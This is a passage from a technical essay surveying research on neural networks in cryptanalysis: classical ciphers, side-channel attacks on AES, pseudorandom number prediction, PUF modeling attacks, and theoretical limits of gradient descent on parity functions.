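$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_i}=-c\cdot 2^{-127}.$$

So the surface isn't perfectly flat, and its slope points towards the right key. But the slope is only about $6\times10^{-39}$ times $c$. To estimate it by drawing keys, the searcher would have to draw the right key by luck, and would then no longer need the slope. So in this case the flatness of one surface does carry over to the other.

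The claim also applies, less directly, when a network with ordinary weights is trained to imitate the cipher. If any two keys give outputs that agree about half the time, the functions they select are nearly uncorrelated. A theorem about gradient descent then shows that the gradient is almost the same whichever of these keys produced the data, so it can hardly move the network towards the right one.

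A network can still have something to learn when every wrong key scores the same. Imagine a cipher with one defect, in which the first output bit is 1 for 60% of inputs, whatever the key, and is otherwise unpredictable. Any wrong key agrees with the true one on this bit with probability $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$, so hill climbing can't find the key. But a network that predicts the bit can lower its squared error from 0.25 to 0.24 by always answering 0.6 instead of 0.5, and gradient descent will find that answer easily. This regularity holds under every key, which is enough to distinguish the cipher's output from random data. Shortened ciphers have subtler regularities of this kind, and Gohr's network used them.

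A network can also fail when a nearly correct key does earn partial credit, as happened with three-round DES. Half of the cipher's output is computed in the second round, before a wrong key bit has affected many other bits, so encrypting with a nearly correct key gets noticeably more than half of the output bits right. The network of Xiao and colleagues still stayed at 50%. Its training adjusted general-purpose weights, and nothing in its design tied them to the key. Neither a lack of partial credit nor randomness therefore explains that failure.

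A cipher can also be weak even if all wrong keys score the same. Suppose the secret is a set of input bits and the output is their XOR. If a guess at the set wrongly includes or omits one bit, its output is wrong whenever that bit is 1, which is for exactly half of all inputs. Every other wrong guess is also wrong on exactly half, so the scores don't show which wrong guesses are closer to the secret. This stops only methods that search by gradually improving a guess. An attacker who knows the form of the function can still calculate the secret by solving linear equations.

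### Historical ciphers

If Schneier's reasoning is right, networks should do well on ciphers where a nearly correct key earns partial credit. Pen-and-paper ciphers are an obvious test. In *Neural Cryptanalysis of Classical Ciphers*, Focardi and Luccio (2018) attacked three of them from the ciphertext alone, using networks with a single hidden layer on a laptop.

The simplest target was the shift cipher, which moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. The network received the frequencies of the 26 letters in the ciphertext and returned the shift. After about 30 seconds of training on 5,097 ciphertexts of 100 words, it found the right shift for all of another 5,097 texts. The attack on the Vigenère cipher, which uses a repeating keyword to give each position its own shift, used the same network. If the keyword has eight letters, every eighth letter of the text has the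 same shift, so the attacker can find each letter of the keyword separately. The attacker then chooses among 26 possibilities eight times, instead of once among $26^8$, or about 209 billion. On texts of 1,000 words, the attack produced no false keys.

The general substitution cipher is harder because it has 26! keys, about $2^{88}$. Matching letters by frequency doesn't solve it, since many letters are about equally common. In one 200-word example, this method placed only five letters correctly, and Focardi and Luccio say it seldom gets more than 10 or 11. They trained a network to tell English from encrypted English by the frequencies of common three-letter sequences. They then fixed the network's weights and ran an ordinary search that swapped letters in the key at random and kept each swap that raised the network's score.

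In their example, the score was 0.38 for the first key, rose to 0.78 after a single swap, and ended at 0.9998 with the text fully decrypted. The training labels were only 1 for English and 0 for ciphertext, so Focardi and Luccio had no guarantee that the network would give half-solved texts scores in between. It did, presumably because a half-solved text has some of the letter sequences of English. The search tried at most 400 swaps from each of ten starting keys, or about 4,000 of the $2^{88}$ possible keys. It recovered the whole key for about 58% of 2,500 texts, and had at most two letters wrong for 93%.

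#### Networks that decrypt directly

Other researchers have dropped the search over keys. *Decipherment as Regression* (Kambhatla, Born and Sarkar, 2023) contrasts the usual search for a key that yields fluent text with its own method, which trains a transformer to predict the plaintext from the ciphertext. The training loss then gives partial credit, because each correct letter lowers it whether or not the network has the whole key.

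In *ALICE*, Shen and Smith (2025) trained a transformer with 85 million parameters to decrypt English quotations, each encrypted with a new random substitution. On unseen texts and keys, it got 1.09% of characters wrong in passages shorter than 128 characters and 0.06% in longer ones. The best earlier neural method got 7.68% wrong in the shorter passages. The transformer often made five or more errors on passages under 30 characters, but no method could solve these reliably because they are too short to determine the key.

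Shen and Smith also restricted the number of different keys in training. A network trained on 1,000 keys did poorly on new ones, but one trained on 1,500 did well. Those 1,500 are only $3.7\times10^{-24}$ of all the keys, so what the network learned from them evidently applied to the rest. To see how the network solved the cipher, they read off its provisional answer after each layer. The early layers worked out the common letters and the later ones assembled words, much as people solve newspaper cryptograms. An early layer could be useful without producing the full solution, because knowing the common letters makes the next step easier.

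*Unsupervised Cipher Cracking Using Discrete GANs* (Gomez, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes CipherGAN, a system trained with even less information. Its training data were a collection of ciphertexts and a separate collection of English, with no indication of which plaintext belonged to which ciphertext. One network turned ciphertext into candidate English, a second, the discriminator, was trained to distinguish the candidates from real English, and the first was trained using the discriminator's output. CipherGAN correctly deciphered between 98.7% and 100% of symbols on shift ciphers, and between 75.7% and 99.7% on a Vigenère cipher with a key of three symbols. The lowest figures came from versions that encrypted whole words from a vocabulary of 200. CipherGAN solved the most frequent symbols first, as expected if each correct symbol earns credit in proportion to how often it appears.

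About three in four of Gomez and colleagues' early experiments failed because the discriminator separated real text from candidates too sharply. It rated every candidate as equally bad, so its output was almost flat around them and gave the first network no gradient to follow. Training worked consistently after they limited how abruptly the output could change and blurred the representation of the real text. This bears on Schneier's point because the cipher had offered partial credit all along, but the first network could use it only once the discriminator's output reflected it.

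#### Where part of the key is all or nothing

A person who knows the length of the keyword can easily break the Vigenère cipher with known plaintext, because each pair of plaintext and ciphertext letters reveals one shift. Korrapati and colleagues, in *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?*, tested whether a transformer could do the same from pairs in its input, without further training. With 32-letter keywords, it decrypted perfectly after 32 pairs, the minimum needed to reveal every shift. With fewer pairs, it did better than simple methods that look up the shifts already seen, because it had learned the letter frequencies of English. This advantage largely disappeared on random letters.

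The transformer had more trouble with the keyword's length. After training only on 32-letter keywords, it could handle a 16-letter keyword, which becomes a 32-letter one when written twice, though it needed 32 known pairs instead of 16. It stayed near chance with a 20-letter keyword, which can't be repeated to make exactly 32 letters. Another transformer, trained on lengths from 4 to 32, levelled off at about 70% accuracy even with 1,535 known pairs. A short conventional program that checked each possible length reached 100% after 32 pairs.

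The network did well on the shifts but badly on the key length, and partial credit may account for the difference. Each correct shift decrypts some letters, but a nearly correct length is of little use because the shifts soon line up with the wrong letters. The experiment can't confirm this, because the transformer had only 9.5 million parameters, and Korrapati and colleagues think that a larger one or longer training might do better.

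#### The Enigma network

*Learning the Enigma with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Greydanus, 2017) reports the most eye-catching result in this area, a network that decrypts messages from the German cipher machine of the Second World War with more than 99% accuracy. (Focardi and Luccio put the accuracy at 96–97%.) But the network received the key along with the ciphertext, so this was not really an attack. The network learned to do what the machine does, which is closer to the work of the Polish cryptographers who reconstructed the Enigma than to breaking messages. Greydanus explicitly says that the aim was not to crack the cipher.

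The task was also much smaller than the real one. The Enigma had over $10^{23}$ configurations, but Greydanus fixed the order of the wheels and their rings, left out the plugboard, and varied only the three starting positions, which left $26^3$, or 17,576, keys. Training used each key hundreds of times, except for one that Greydanus held back as a test, which the network passed. Training took several days and at least a million examples.

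Greydanus did train networks to recover keys for two simpler ciphers, given both plaintext and ciphertext. Accuracy was above 99% on Vigenère with keywords of one to six letters, and above 95% on Autokey, which uses the keyword once and then uses the message as the key. Greydanus left recovering Enigma keys as future work. The Enigma experiment therefore shows that a network can learn a fairly complicated mechanical cipher when it has the key, but provides little evidence about whether a network can search for the key.

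#### How far the successes go

A partial solution is sometimes useful in itself. *Solving Historical Dictionary Codes with a Neural Language Model*, a 2020 study, describes an attack on letters to and from the American general James Wilkinson, whose code replaced words by reference to a book. The attack recovered 75.1% of the words, which is enough to be useful to a historian. By contrast, an AES key with three quarters of its bits right would be useless unless the attacker also knew which bits were right.

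Success also depends on how much the cipher and the text reveal. *Attention-Augmented LSTMs for Automatic Homophonic Ciphertext Decipherment* (2026) points out that several earlier neural results, including CipherGAN's, involved clean ciphertexts, modern language and simple ciphers. A homophonic cipher gives common letters several substitutes, which flattens the frequencies these networks rely on. Historical documents also have damage, old spelling and copying errors.

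### Measurements from a working device

Old ciphers differ from AES in many ways, so their general weakness could explain the networks' success. Side-channel analysis allows a better comparison because the cipher and the key stay the same. Schneier's "You either recover the key or you don't" assumes that the attacker sees only the cipher's inputs and outputs. But a chip running AES computes many intermediate values, and its power use and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with them.

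Early in the first round, before the avalanche has begun, the chip handles some values that each depend on one byte of the plaintext and one byte of the key. *SoK: Deep Learning-based Physical Side-channel Analysis* (Picek, Perin and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual strategy as divide and conquer. The attacker compares the measurements with those predicted for each possible value of a key byte, chooses the best match, and moves on to the next byte. With 256 possibilities for each of 16 bytes, the attacker has to score 4,096 candidates instead of $2^{128}$. A guess with one wrong bit may be no better than any other wrong guess for that byte, but the attacker can score all 256.

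The measurements make it feasible to attack a full-strength cipher just by letting the attacker score parts of the key. This is good evidence for Schneier's reason, that learning needs some answers to be better than others. It is also a counterexample to the conclusion that neural networks are of little use for cryptanalysis, unless that conclusion is limited to attackers who see only inputs and outputs.

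Attackers usually use neural networks for profiling. They measure a copy of the target device under known keys, then train a network to estimate from a measurement which value the chip was handling. The estimates for the target device can be quite poor. If they favour the correct value even slightly, combining them over many measurements will rank the correct key byte first. Older profiling methods assumed that the noise follows a bell curve, whereas a network can learn its shape from the data. Masure, Dumas and Prouff (2019), in *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning for Side-Channel Analysis*, argue from information theory that the standard classification loss is a sound choice for this task.

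According to a survey by Picek and colleagues, deep learning entered the field in 2016, when Houssem Maghrebi and others used convolutional networks, which are best known for image recognition. They count 183 papers on the subject over about six years. In 2017 Eleonora Cagli and others found that these networks could handle misaligned measurements, which deliberate or accidental timing variations often cause. Picek and colleagues note that security laboratories have since adopted these techniques as standard tools for certifying devices.

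#### Taking the credit away again

Engineers defend devices by weakening the link between the measurements and the key. Hiding adds noise or random delays. Masking combines each sensitive value with a fresh random number, and the chip computes on the result. A single masked value reveals nothing about the key, so scoring key candidates against it is as hopeless as scoring whole AES keys by their output. The attacker has to combine it with information about the mask, which may also leak because the chip handles it too. Masure and colleagues prove that masking, and shuffling the order of operations, remain sound defences against deep learning. A network can learn to combine leaks, but it is limited to the information in the measurements.

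Researchers needed a common test to compare methods, partly because early authors often kept their networks' settings secret. In *Study of Deep Learning Techniques for Side-Channel Analysis and Introduction to ASCAD*, Prouff, Strullu and colleagues (2018) released electromagnetic measurements of a masked AES implementation, along with its source code. Their own tests, published in a journal in 2020, confirmed that convolutional networks work well. In *Machine Learning-Based AES Key Recovery via Side-Channel Analysis on the ASCAD Dataset* (2025), a convolutional network identified a key byte from about 65 measurements in ASCAD's fixed-key dataset, even though its loss on held-out data showed overfitting. This is possible because the right byte can rank first even when the network's probabilities are inaccurate.

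Success on ASCAD may overstate what networks can do against good masking. In *A Second Look at the ASCAD Databases*, Egger et al. (2022) ran conventional statistical attacks on the same data. On the fixed-key set, they recovered each of the two unmasked key bytes after 14 measurements. Masking should protect the other fourteen bytes from attacks that look at one moment at a time, but such attacks recovered nine of them, after 2,280 to 34,660 measurements. Egger et al. therefore ask whether networks exploit these unintended leaks. The counts aren't directly comparable with the network's 65 measurements, because the conventional attacks had no copy of the device to practise on.

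The best current attacks need even less data. Karayalcin, Krcek and Picek (2025), in a review with the same title as the 2023 survey, write that deep learning can break several targets from a single measurement, with little need to prepare the data by hand. They also found that fully reproducing published results is difficult and requires a careful experimental set-up.

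## The claim that neural networks cannot handle discrete operations

Side-channel measurements are voltages and field strengths, which vary smoothly, so neural networks' success on them is weak evidence about how networks handle bits. A cipher turns bits into other bits using XOR, table lookups and modular addition, whereas a network multiplies and adds real numbers. In their slides on the AES network, Shamir and colleagues call cryptography "essentially digital" and deep learning "essentially analog", and add that the two fields have had almost no intersection so far. Some people think this mismatch is why networks fail at cryptanalysis.

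The idea goes back at least to *Perceptrons* (1969), in which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. They proved that such a network can't compute whether the number of ones among its inputs is odd, unless one of its fixed input detectors looks at all of the inputs. The smallest case is XOR, and for a single unit the proof takes a few lines. Suppose the unit outputs 1 when $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$ is positive and 0 otherwise. To compute XOR, it needs

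$$b\le 0,\qquad w_1+w_2+b\le 0,\qquad w_1+b>0,\qquad w_2+b>0.$$

Adding the two conditions on the left gives $w_1+w_2+2b\le 0$. Adding the two on the right gives $w_1+w_2+2b>0$, so no weights satisfy all four conditions. This is the result that Abadi and Andersen recalled.

One hidden layer removes the obstacle, as the AES network's two-neuron XOR showed. Modular addition is hardly more difficult. If $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers from 0 to 255 and $s=a+b$, then

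$$a+b \bmod 256 = s-256\,\bigl[\mathrm{ReLU}(s-255)-\mathrm{ReLU}(s-256)\bigr].$$

The bracket is 0 for $s \le 255$ and 1 for $s \ge 256$, so the formula subtracts 256 exactly when the sum overflows. Lookup tables can be built as in the AES network. Networks can therefore compute all of these operations exactly, so the claim can only be about training.

### What has to be smooth

Abadi and Andersen's other remark, that cryptographic functions are generally not differentiable, does concern training. It is correct, but it matters in fewer situations than one might expect. For one example with input $x$ and correct answer $y$, gradient descent uses the derivative

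$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\bigl(h(\theta,x)-y\bigr)^2=2\bigl(h(\theta,x)-y\bigr)\frac{\partial h}{\partial\theta}.$$

Training requires the network's output to vary smoothly with its weights, but the function that produced the correct answer $y$ doesn't have to be smooth, because $y$ enters training only as a number. A network that classifies photographs as cats or dogs also learns from discrete labels. Bellini and colleagues' networks learned arbitrary functions of three relevant bits, a class that includes XOR.

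Differentiability does matter when the cipher is part of the system being trained. Abadi and Andersen wanted networks to learn which parts of a message to encrypt, and an ordinary cipher in the middle would have blocked the gradient, so they had the networks learn their own encryption. Two networks shared a key of 16, 32 or 64 bits and had to communicate while a third eavesdropped. XORing the message with the key would have been a perfect solution, and Abadi and Andersen had chosen a design that could learn such mixing. The networks found other schemes, with ciphertexts made of real numbers, and the eavesdropper could usually recover slightly more bits than by guessing. Perhaps gradient descent doesn't readily find exact bit operations when an approximate scheme works almost as well, but one experiment of this kind is weak evidence.

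Whether a network treats 1.0 and 1.5 as close together depends on how the experimenter encodes the data. A transformer usually gives each symbol its own list of adjustable numbers, called an embedding. Training determines which symbols get similar embeddings, so those for 1,000 and 1,001 need not be similar.

### Predicting pseudorandom numbers

Pseudorandom number generators provide a good test, because they use the same sorts of operations as ciphers but vary widely in difficulty. A generator is a program that turns a starting value into a long sequence of numbers that should pass statistical tests for randomness. A linear congruential generator, one of the simplest kinds, computes each number from the last:

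$$x_{t+1}=(a\,x_t+c)\bmod m.$$

Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers to predict the next number in such sequences. They tested each transformer on multipliers $a$ and increments $c$ that were absent from its training data, so it had to work out the rule from the numbers it was shown. A one-layer transformer was enough for $m=2{,}048$, and a two-layer transformer reached 100% accuracy for $m=2^{32}$. The amount of the sequence a transformer had to see first grew roughly as $m^{1/4}$, so a modulus 16 times as large requires about twice as many numbers.

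A small example makes it clear why this is possible. With $m=16$, $a=5$, $c=3$ and a start at 0, the sequence is

$$0,\ 3,\ 2,\ 13,\ 4,\ 7,\ 6,\ 1,\ 8,\ 11,\ 10,\ 5,\ 12,\ 15,\ 14,\ 9,$$

after which it repeats. The numbers look jumbled, but they alternate between even and odd, so the lowest bit repeats every two steps. The lowest two bits repeat every four steps and the lowest three every eight. If one reads only every fourth number, the jumble disappears: 0, 4, 8, 12.

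Tao and colleagues found that the transformers had learned to use this. Accuracy jumped at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, as each further bit completed its cycle. The embeddings grouped numbers by their remainder after division by 2, by 4 and by higher powers of two. To predict a number, the single-layer transformer relied mainly on an earlier one, whose distance back was the largest available power of two. It copied that number's low bits and used other positions to work out the high bits. When Tao and colleagues blocked all but the strongest of these links, the transformer could still copy the low bits but not predict the high ones. This is better evidence than accuracy alone because it ties the prediction to a particular calculation.

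Tao and colleagues also tried the harder task in which the modulus is unknown. A transformer needed at least three layers, training was sensitive to its settings, and the tests stopped at a modulus of $2^{16}$. To measure how the task scales, they required only 60% accuracy. One part of a transformer they examined picked out the largest number so far, which serves as an estimate of the modulus. In one case the estimate was 2,033 and the true modulus was 2,048. They argue that the transformer can correct such an error. It had already matched the lowest five bits, which suggests that the modulus is a multiple of 32. Since 2,033/32 is about 63.5, the nearest whole multiple is 64, and 64 × 32 = 2,048. They have not fully traced how the transformer calculates the higher digits. If they are right, an approximate value helped the transformer with a problem that has only exact answers.

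#### Adding XOR and rotations

A permuted congruential generator uses the sequence above as its hidden internal state. For each output, it XORs the state with a shifted copy of itself, rotates some of the bits and discards the rest. The default generator in NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical work, belongs to this family. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained transformers on small versions, with moduli from $2^{14}$ to $2^{22}$. The tests again used multipliers and increments that did not appear in training.

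The transformers got more than 90% of predictions right after seeing about $\tfrac12\sqrt m$ outputs, which is 128 for $m=2^{16}$ and 1,024 for $m=2^{22}$. The sequences repeat only after 65,536 steps and about four million steps respectively, so the transformers did not rely on seeing a repeat. They had not memorised the generators either, since for $m=2^{16}$ the training data covered about 0.2% of the valid pairs of multiplier and increment. A single transformer trained on four kinds of generator at once exceeded 90% accuracy on all of them after 512 outputs.

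Tao and Barkeshli also tested how much of each number they could hide from the transformer. For a plain linear congruential generator with a 16-bit state, they revealed only the top bit of each number. By the 256th output, the transformer predicted that bit correctly 95% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Evidently, a network can learn from yes-or-no outputs if it sees enough of them.

Training became difficult as the modulus grew. At $m=2^{20}$, a transformer that started from random weights was still at 4% accuracy after 75,000 steps. One that started from weights trained on $m=2^{18}$ avoided the long stall and ended with much higher accuracy. Both runs involved the same operations, so the operations can't have caused the first run's low accuracy. Tao and Barkeshli trace the benefit largely to the embeddings. Training had grouped the outputs by how many zeros they contain in binary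 and how many separate runs those zeros form, and rotating the bits changes neither number. The same grouping works for larger moduli, so a transformer that starts with it doesn't have to learn it again.

NumPy's default generator has a 128-bit state. If the rule of $\tfrac12\sqrt m$ continued to hold, a transformer would need $2^{63}$ outputs, about nine billion billion. Tao and Barkeshli cite a conventional attack from 2020 that needs 64 outputs and at most about 20,000 hours of processor time. The tasks differ, because that attack assumes the attacker knows the multiplier and the modulus, which the transformers were not given, but the difference in data is still enormous.

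None of these generators is meant to be cryptographically secure, and the smallest are weak even by ordinary standards. Linear congruential generators need 88 bits of state to pass BigCrush, a demanding set of statistical tests, and the largest that Tao and colleagues used had 32. Tao and Barkeshli leave secure generators to future work. But the networks did learn permuted generators, which use modular addition, rotation and XOR, the same operations that make up each round of Speck. So these operations alone can't explain why Chong and Salam's small networks learned nothing from three rounds of Speck. A more likely explanation is that the generators, unlike Speck, are easy to start learning, because their low bits repeat quickly, and each further bit a network learns then improves its predictions.

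### Chips with one-bit answers

Another test comes from a hardware circuit called a physical unclonable function, or PUF, which acts as a chip's fingerprint. Small manufacturing differences make every copy respond differently, so a chip can identify itself by its responses without storing a key. In the common arbiter design, two electrical signals race through a row of stages. Each bit of the input, called a challenge, determines whether the signals swap paths at one stage. A component at the end outputs a single bit showing which signal arrived first. With 64 stages there are $2^{64}$ challenges, far too many to record.

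Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions*, showed that a learner can predict the responses anyway. For a challenge $b_1\dots b_k$, the standard model of the circuit is

$$t=\mathrm{sgn}\Bigl(w_{k+1}+\sum_{l=1}^{k}w_l\,\Phi_l\Bigr),\qquad \Phi_l=\prod_{i=l}^{k}(1-2b_i).$$

The response $t$ is +1 or −1, and the weights $w_l$ depend on the chip's delays, which the attacker doesn't know. Each $\Phi_l$ is +1 if the number of ones from stage $l$ onwards is even, and −1 if it is odd, so the rule involves XORs of up to 64 bits. But these XORs are the same for every chip, and the attacker can compute them in advance. The rest of the rule is a weighted sum with a threshold, which is the kind of unit that cannot compute XOR by itself.

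Rührmair and colleagues fitted the weights by logistic regression, which replaces the abrupt threshold with a smooth probability during training. For 64 stages, 640 challenge-response pairs were enough for 95% accuracy and 2,555 for 99%. Reaching 99% took 0.13 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer. As a rule of thumb, an error rate of $\varepsilon$ requires about $0.5\,(k+1)/\varepsilon$ examples. A single response doesn't reveal how close the race was, but a few thousand together determine the delays quite precisely. These chips were simulated, and real ones are noisy. When Rührmair and colleagues flipped some of the training responses in tests on a harder design, described below, the method still worked if given three or four times as much data.

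How well the learner does therefore depends heavily on how its input is represented. The response is a complicated function of the raw challenge bits but a simple function of the XORs. Tao and colleagues found something similar with number generators. Writing the numbers in base 256 helped when the modulus was a power of two, and base 243, which is $3^5$, helped when it was a power of three.

#### Why combining outputs makes it harder

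Designers responded by giving the same challenge to several arbiter circuits and releasing only the XOR of their outputs. According to *Breaking XOR Arbiter PUFs with Chosen Challenge Attack* (Sayadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), people generally believed that this made the difficulty of an attack grow exponentially with the number of circuits.

A short calculation shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose a learner's model of circuit $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, and that errors on different circuits are independent. Its prediction of the XOR of $n$ circuits is then right with probability

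$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\prod_{i=1}^{n}(2p_i-1).$$

If the learner predicts each circuit's response correctly with probability $p=0.6$, its overall prediction is right 60% of the time with one circuit, 50.08% with four, and 50.003% with six. If its model of any one circuit is still at 50%, the overall prediction is also at 50%, however good the other models are. Early in training, when every model is poor, improving one of them hardly changes the loss. The responses were already discrete with a single circuit, so the added difficulty comes from multiplying the responses together.

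Six circuits of 64 stages have only 390 unknown weights, and Rührmair and colleagues found that the minimum amount of data grows in proportion to the number of weights. But their training often got stuck and had to start again from new random weights. The expected number of restarts seemed to depend on the size of the problem when rewritten as a single weighted sum. By their formula, that sum has about 680,000 terms for four circuits and 83 million for six.

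Training with more data takes fewer restarts, so the published data requirements depend on how much computing time people were willing to use. Georg Becker gives figures from a 2015 scaling study in which a little over a quarter of the runs succeeded at each size. *A New Security Boundary of Component Differentially Challenged XOR PUFs*, from 2022, extends the comparison. The table shows the examples used for 64-stage circuits. All results are from logistic regression unless marked as a neural network.

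| Circuits combined by XOR | Rührmair and colleagues | Becker | *A New Security Boundary of Component Differentially Challenged XOR PUFs* (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12,000 (under 4 minutes) | 12,000 | |
| 5 | 80,000 (2 hours) | 90,000 | |
| 6 | 200,000 (31 hours) | 750,000 | 2.5 million (2 minutes) |
| 7 | | | 10 million (30 minutes) |
| 8 | | | 40 million (1 hour) |
| 9 | | | 100 million, failed after 48 hours; neural network, 40 million (10 minutes) |

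In the last row, the neural network beat the established method on a discrete problem, reaching 99% accuracy where logistic regression failed. *Neural Network Modeling Attacks on Arbiter-PUF-Based Designs* (2022) reports that networks need about a tenth of the data previously known to be enough, on both simulated and real chips, and recommends them as a standard tool for testing these designs.

The feed-forward design is a fairer test of the argument about smoothness, because it puts an abrupt decision inside the circuit. An extra component compares the two signals partway through, and the result controls a later stage. This makes the natural model of the circuit non-differentiable, and Rührmair and colleagues could fit it by logistic regression only in special cases with one or two of these feed-forward loops. They therefore used evolution strategies, which need no gradient because they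 change the weights at random and keep the best candidates. The best of 40 runs predicted a circuit with eight loops at 99.5% accuracy. *Neural Network Modeling Attacks* later covered feed-forward designs too. A network can learn such a circuit because it only has to reproduce the responses, not the abrupt comparison inside the circuit.

An attacker can also get round the XOR by finding information about one circuit at a time. Becker did this in 2015 using the noise in repeated responses, and Sayadi and colleagues did it for noiseless circuits by choosing related challenges. Both methods let the attacker improve the model of each circuit separately, which restores the partial credit that the XOR had removed.

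*Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (Fei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeating pattern in which designers add complexity, test it against existing attacks, and then see a new attack defeat it. The Interpose PUF, for example, was introduced in 2018 and broken in 2020. Designs have often passed standard randomness tests and then turned out to be easy to model, so passing is poor evidence of security. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) likewise warns against inferring unpredictability from the number of challenges. Ciphers use the same discrete operations but have a much better record than PUFs, so their strength must come from how designers combine those operations.

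### What happens when a cipher accepts fractions

Discreteness does protect a cipher in one respect, as Shamir and colleagues found when they used a neural network with real-valued inputs to compute AES. The network gives the right ciphertext for every message made of zeros and ones, but it also produces an output for a message whose first "bit" is 0.3. AES is not defined for such a message, so decades of analysis of AES don't cover it.

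They proved that the natural ways of writing block ciphers as networks are insecure if an attacker may submit such inputs. The attack takes linear time, so the work grows in proportion to the size of the input instead of doubling with each additional key bit. It succeeded every time they tried it on the network for full AES-128. According to the abstract of an early version of the work, which Schneier (2025) drew attention to in *Implementing Cryptography in AI Systems*, the tests consisted of finding randomly chosen keys.

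This matters to anyone who wants to build a secret key into a network, for instance so that a model can decrypt its input or check that a user has permission. Shamir and colleagues also propose a protection that works for any cryptographic function, and prove that the protected network is correct and secure. The protection adds a fixed number of layers and a number of neurons proportional to the function's size.

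The attack does not threaten AES in ordinary use, because a normal implementation does not accept 0.3 as a bit, and recorded plaintexts and ciphertexts contain no fractions. Cryptanalysts, not a trained network, devised it. But it shows that restricting the inputs to bits helped keep the key safe. Discreteness is an obstacle for an attacker who wants to probe a cipher between its permitted values or follow a gradient back through it to the key. A network that learns from a function's outputs does neither, and the generators and chips show that it can learn discrete functions well. It has much more trouble when the answer depends on the XOR of many things that it must learn together.

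## What is proved about gradient descent on parity functions

An XOR of many unknown bits is the best-understood case in which gradient descent fails, and its simplest form is the parity function. Someone picks a secret set of positions in an $n$-bit string. The function outputs 1 if the number of ones in those positions is odd, and 0 if it is even. If $s_i$ is 1 for the positions in the set and 0 for the others, then

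$$y=s_1x_1+s_2x_2+\dots+s_nx_n \bmod 2.$$

The secret $s$ works like an $n$-bit key, so there are $2^n$ parity functions. The learner receives random strings with their outputs and has to predict the output for new strings.

Parity functions provide a better argument than May's needle for the view that neural networks are useless for cryptanalysis. The results on parities concern the loss over network weights rather than over keys, and most of them are theorems.

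They start from the fact that any two parity functions are uncorrelated. Write the outputs as +1 and −1, so that $p_S(x)=(-1)^{\sum_{i\in S}x_i}$ for a secret set $S$. The correlation of two functions is the average of their product over all inputs. It is 1 if they always agree, −1 if they never do, and 0 if they agree half the time. When one multiplies $p_S$ by $p_T$, the positions in both sets cancel. Let $D$ be the set of positions that are in only one of them. Then

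$$\mathbb{E}_x[p_S(x)\,p_T(x)]=\prod_{i\in D}\mathbb{E}\bigl[(-1)^{x_i}\bigr]=\prod_{i\in D}\Bigl(\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot(-1)\Bigr)=0 .$$

For example, $x_1\oplus x_2$ and $x_1\oplus x_3$ agree exactly when $x_2=x_3$, which is half the time.

This depends on the inputs being uniformly random. If each bit were 1 only a quarter of the time, each factor in the product would be ½ instead of 0. Two parities that differ in one position would then agree on 75% of inputs, so a nearly correct guess at the secret would predict better than chance.

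Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained networks with one hidden layer on random parities. The layer had ten units per input bit, more than enough to represent any parity. Accuracy after a given number of training steps fell as the input strings got longer. At around 30 bits, the networks did no better than chance in any reasonable time.

### How much the gradient depends on the secret

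To explain the failure, they calculated how much the gradient changes when the secret changes. Let $f$ be the target function, let $h(\theta,x)$ be the network's output, and let the loss be half the average squared error. The gradient is then

$$\nabla L_f(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[h(\theta,x)\,\nabla h(\theta,x)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[f(x)\,\nabla h(\theta,x)\bigr].$$

The first term is the same for every target, so any information in the gradient about the secret must be in the second term, which consists of correlations between the target and the network's derivatives.

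No function can correlate well with many targets that are uncorrelated with each other. If its average square is 1 and so is theirs, the squares of its correlations with them add up to at most 1. So it could have a correlation of 1 with a single parity, or of 0.1 with a hundred, but not of 0.1 with a million. Apply this to the derivative for each weight, add up the results and average over a family $\mathcal{H}$ of mutually uncorrelated targets. This gives the bound

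$$\mathbb{E}_{f\in\mathcal H}\bigl\|\nabla L_f(\theta)-\mathbb{E}_{f'\in\mathcal H}\nabla L_{f'}(\theta)\bigr\|^2\;\le\;\frac{G(\theta)^2}{|\mathcal H|},$$

where $G(\theta)^2$ is an upper limit on the average squared length of $\nabla h$. The left-hand side is the variance of the gradient over the choice of target. The bound holds at every setting of the weights and for every architecture, so a deeper or wider network affects it only through $G$.

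For parities, $|\mathcal H|=2^n$, so the part of the gradient that depends on the secret has a typical size of at most $G\cdot2^{-n/2}$. In practice, training estimates the gradient from a batch of $B$ examples, with a sampling error of about $G/\sqrt B$. The values in the table are for $G=1$.

| Bits | Possible secrets | Typical size of the part that depends on the secret, at most | Examples per step for an equally small sampling error |
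|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.03 | 1,024 |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 0.00003 | 1.1 billion |
| 128 | $3.4\times10^{38}$ | $5\times10^{-20}$ | $3.4\times10^{38}$ |

With 10 bits, a batch of a few thousand examples is enough to see the difference between secrets. With 30 bits, a batch of 1,000 has a sampling error of about 0.03, which is a thousand times too large. With 128 bits, even perfect averages would not help, because standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds numbers near 1 by up to $6\times10^{-8}$, about a trillion times the difference between secrets. 64-bit arithmetic would still be about 2,000 times too coarse.

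The bound alone doesn't prove that training fails. Many tiny steps in the right direction might add up, and the sampling error carries information because it comes from correctly labelled examples. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a formal proof of failure needs a model in which the learner receives each gradient with an arbitrary error, which can be much smaller than machine precision. In the strictest versions of this model, an adversary picks the error.

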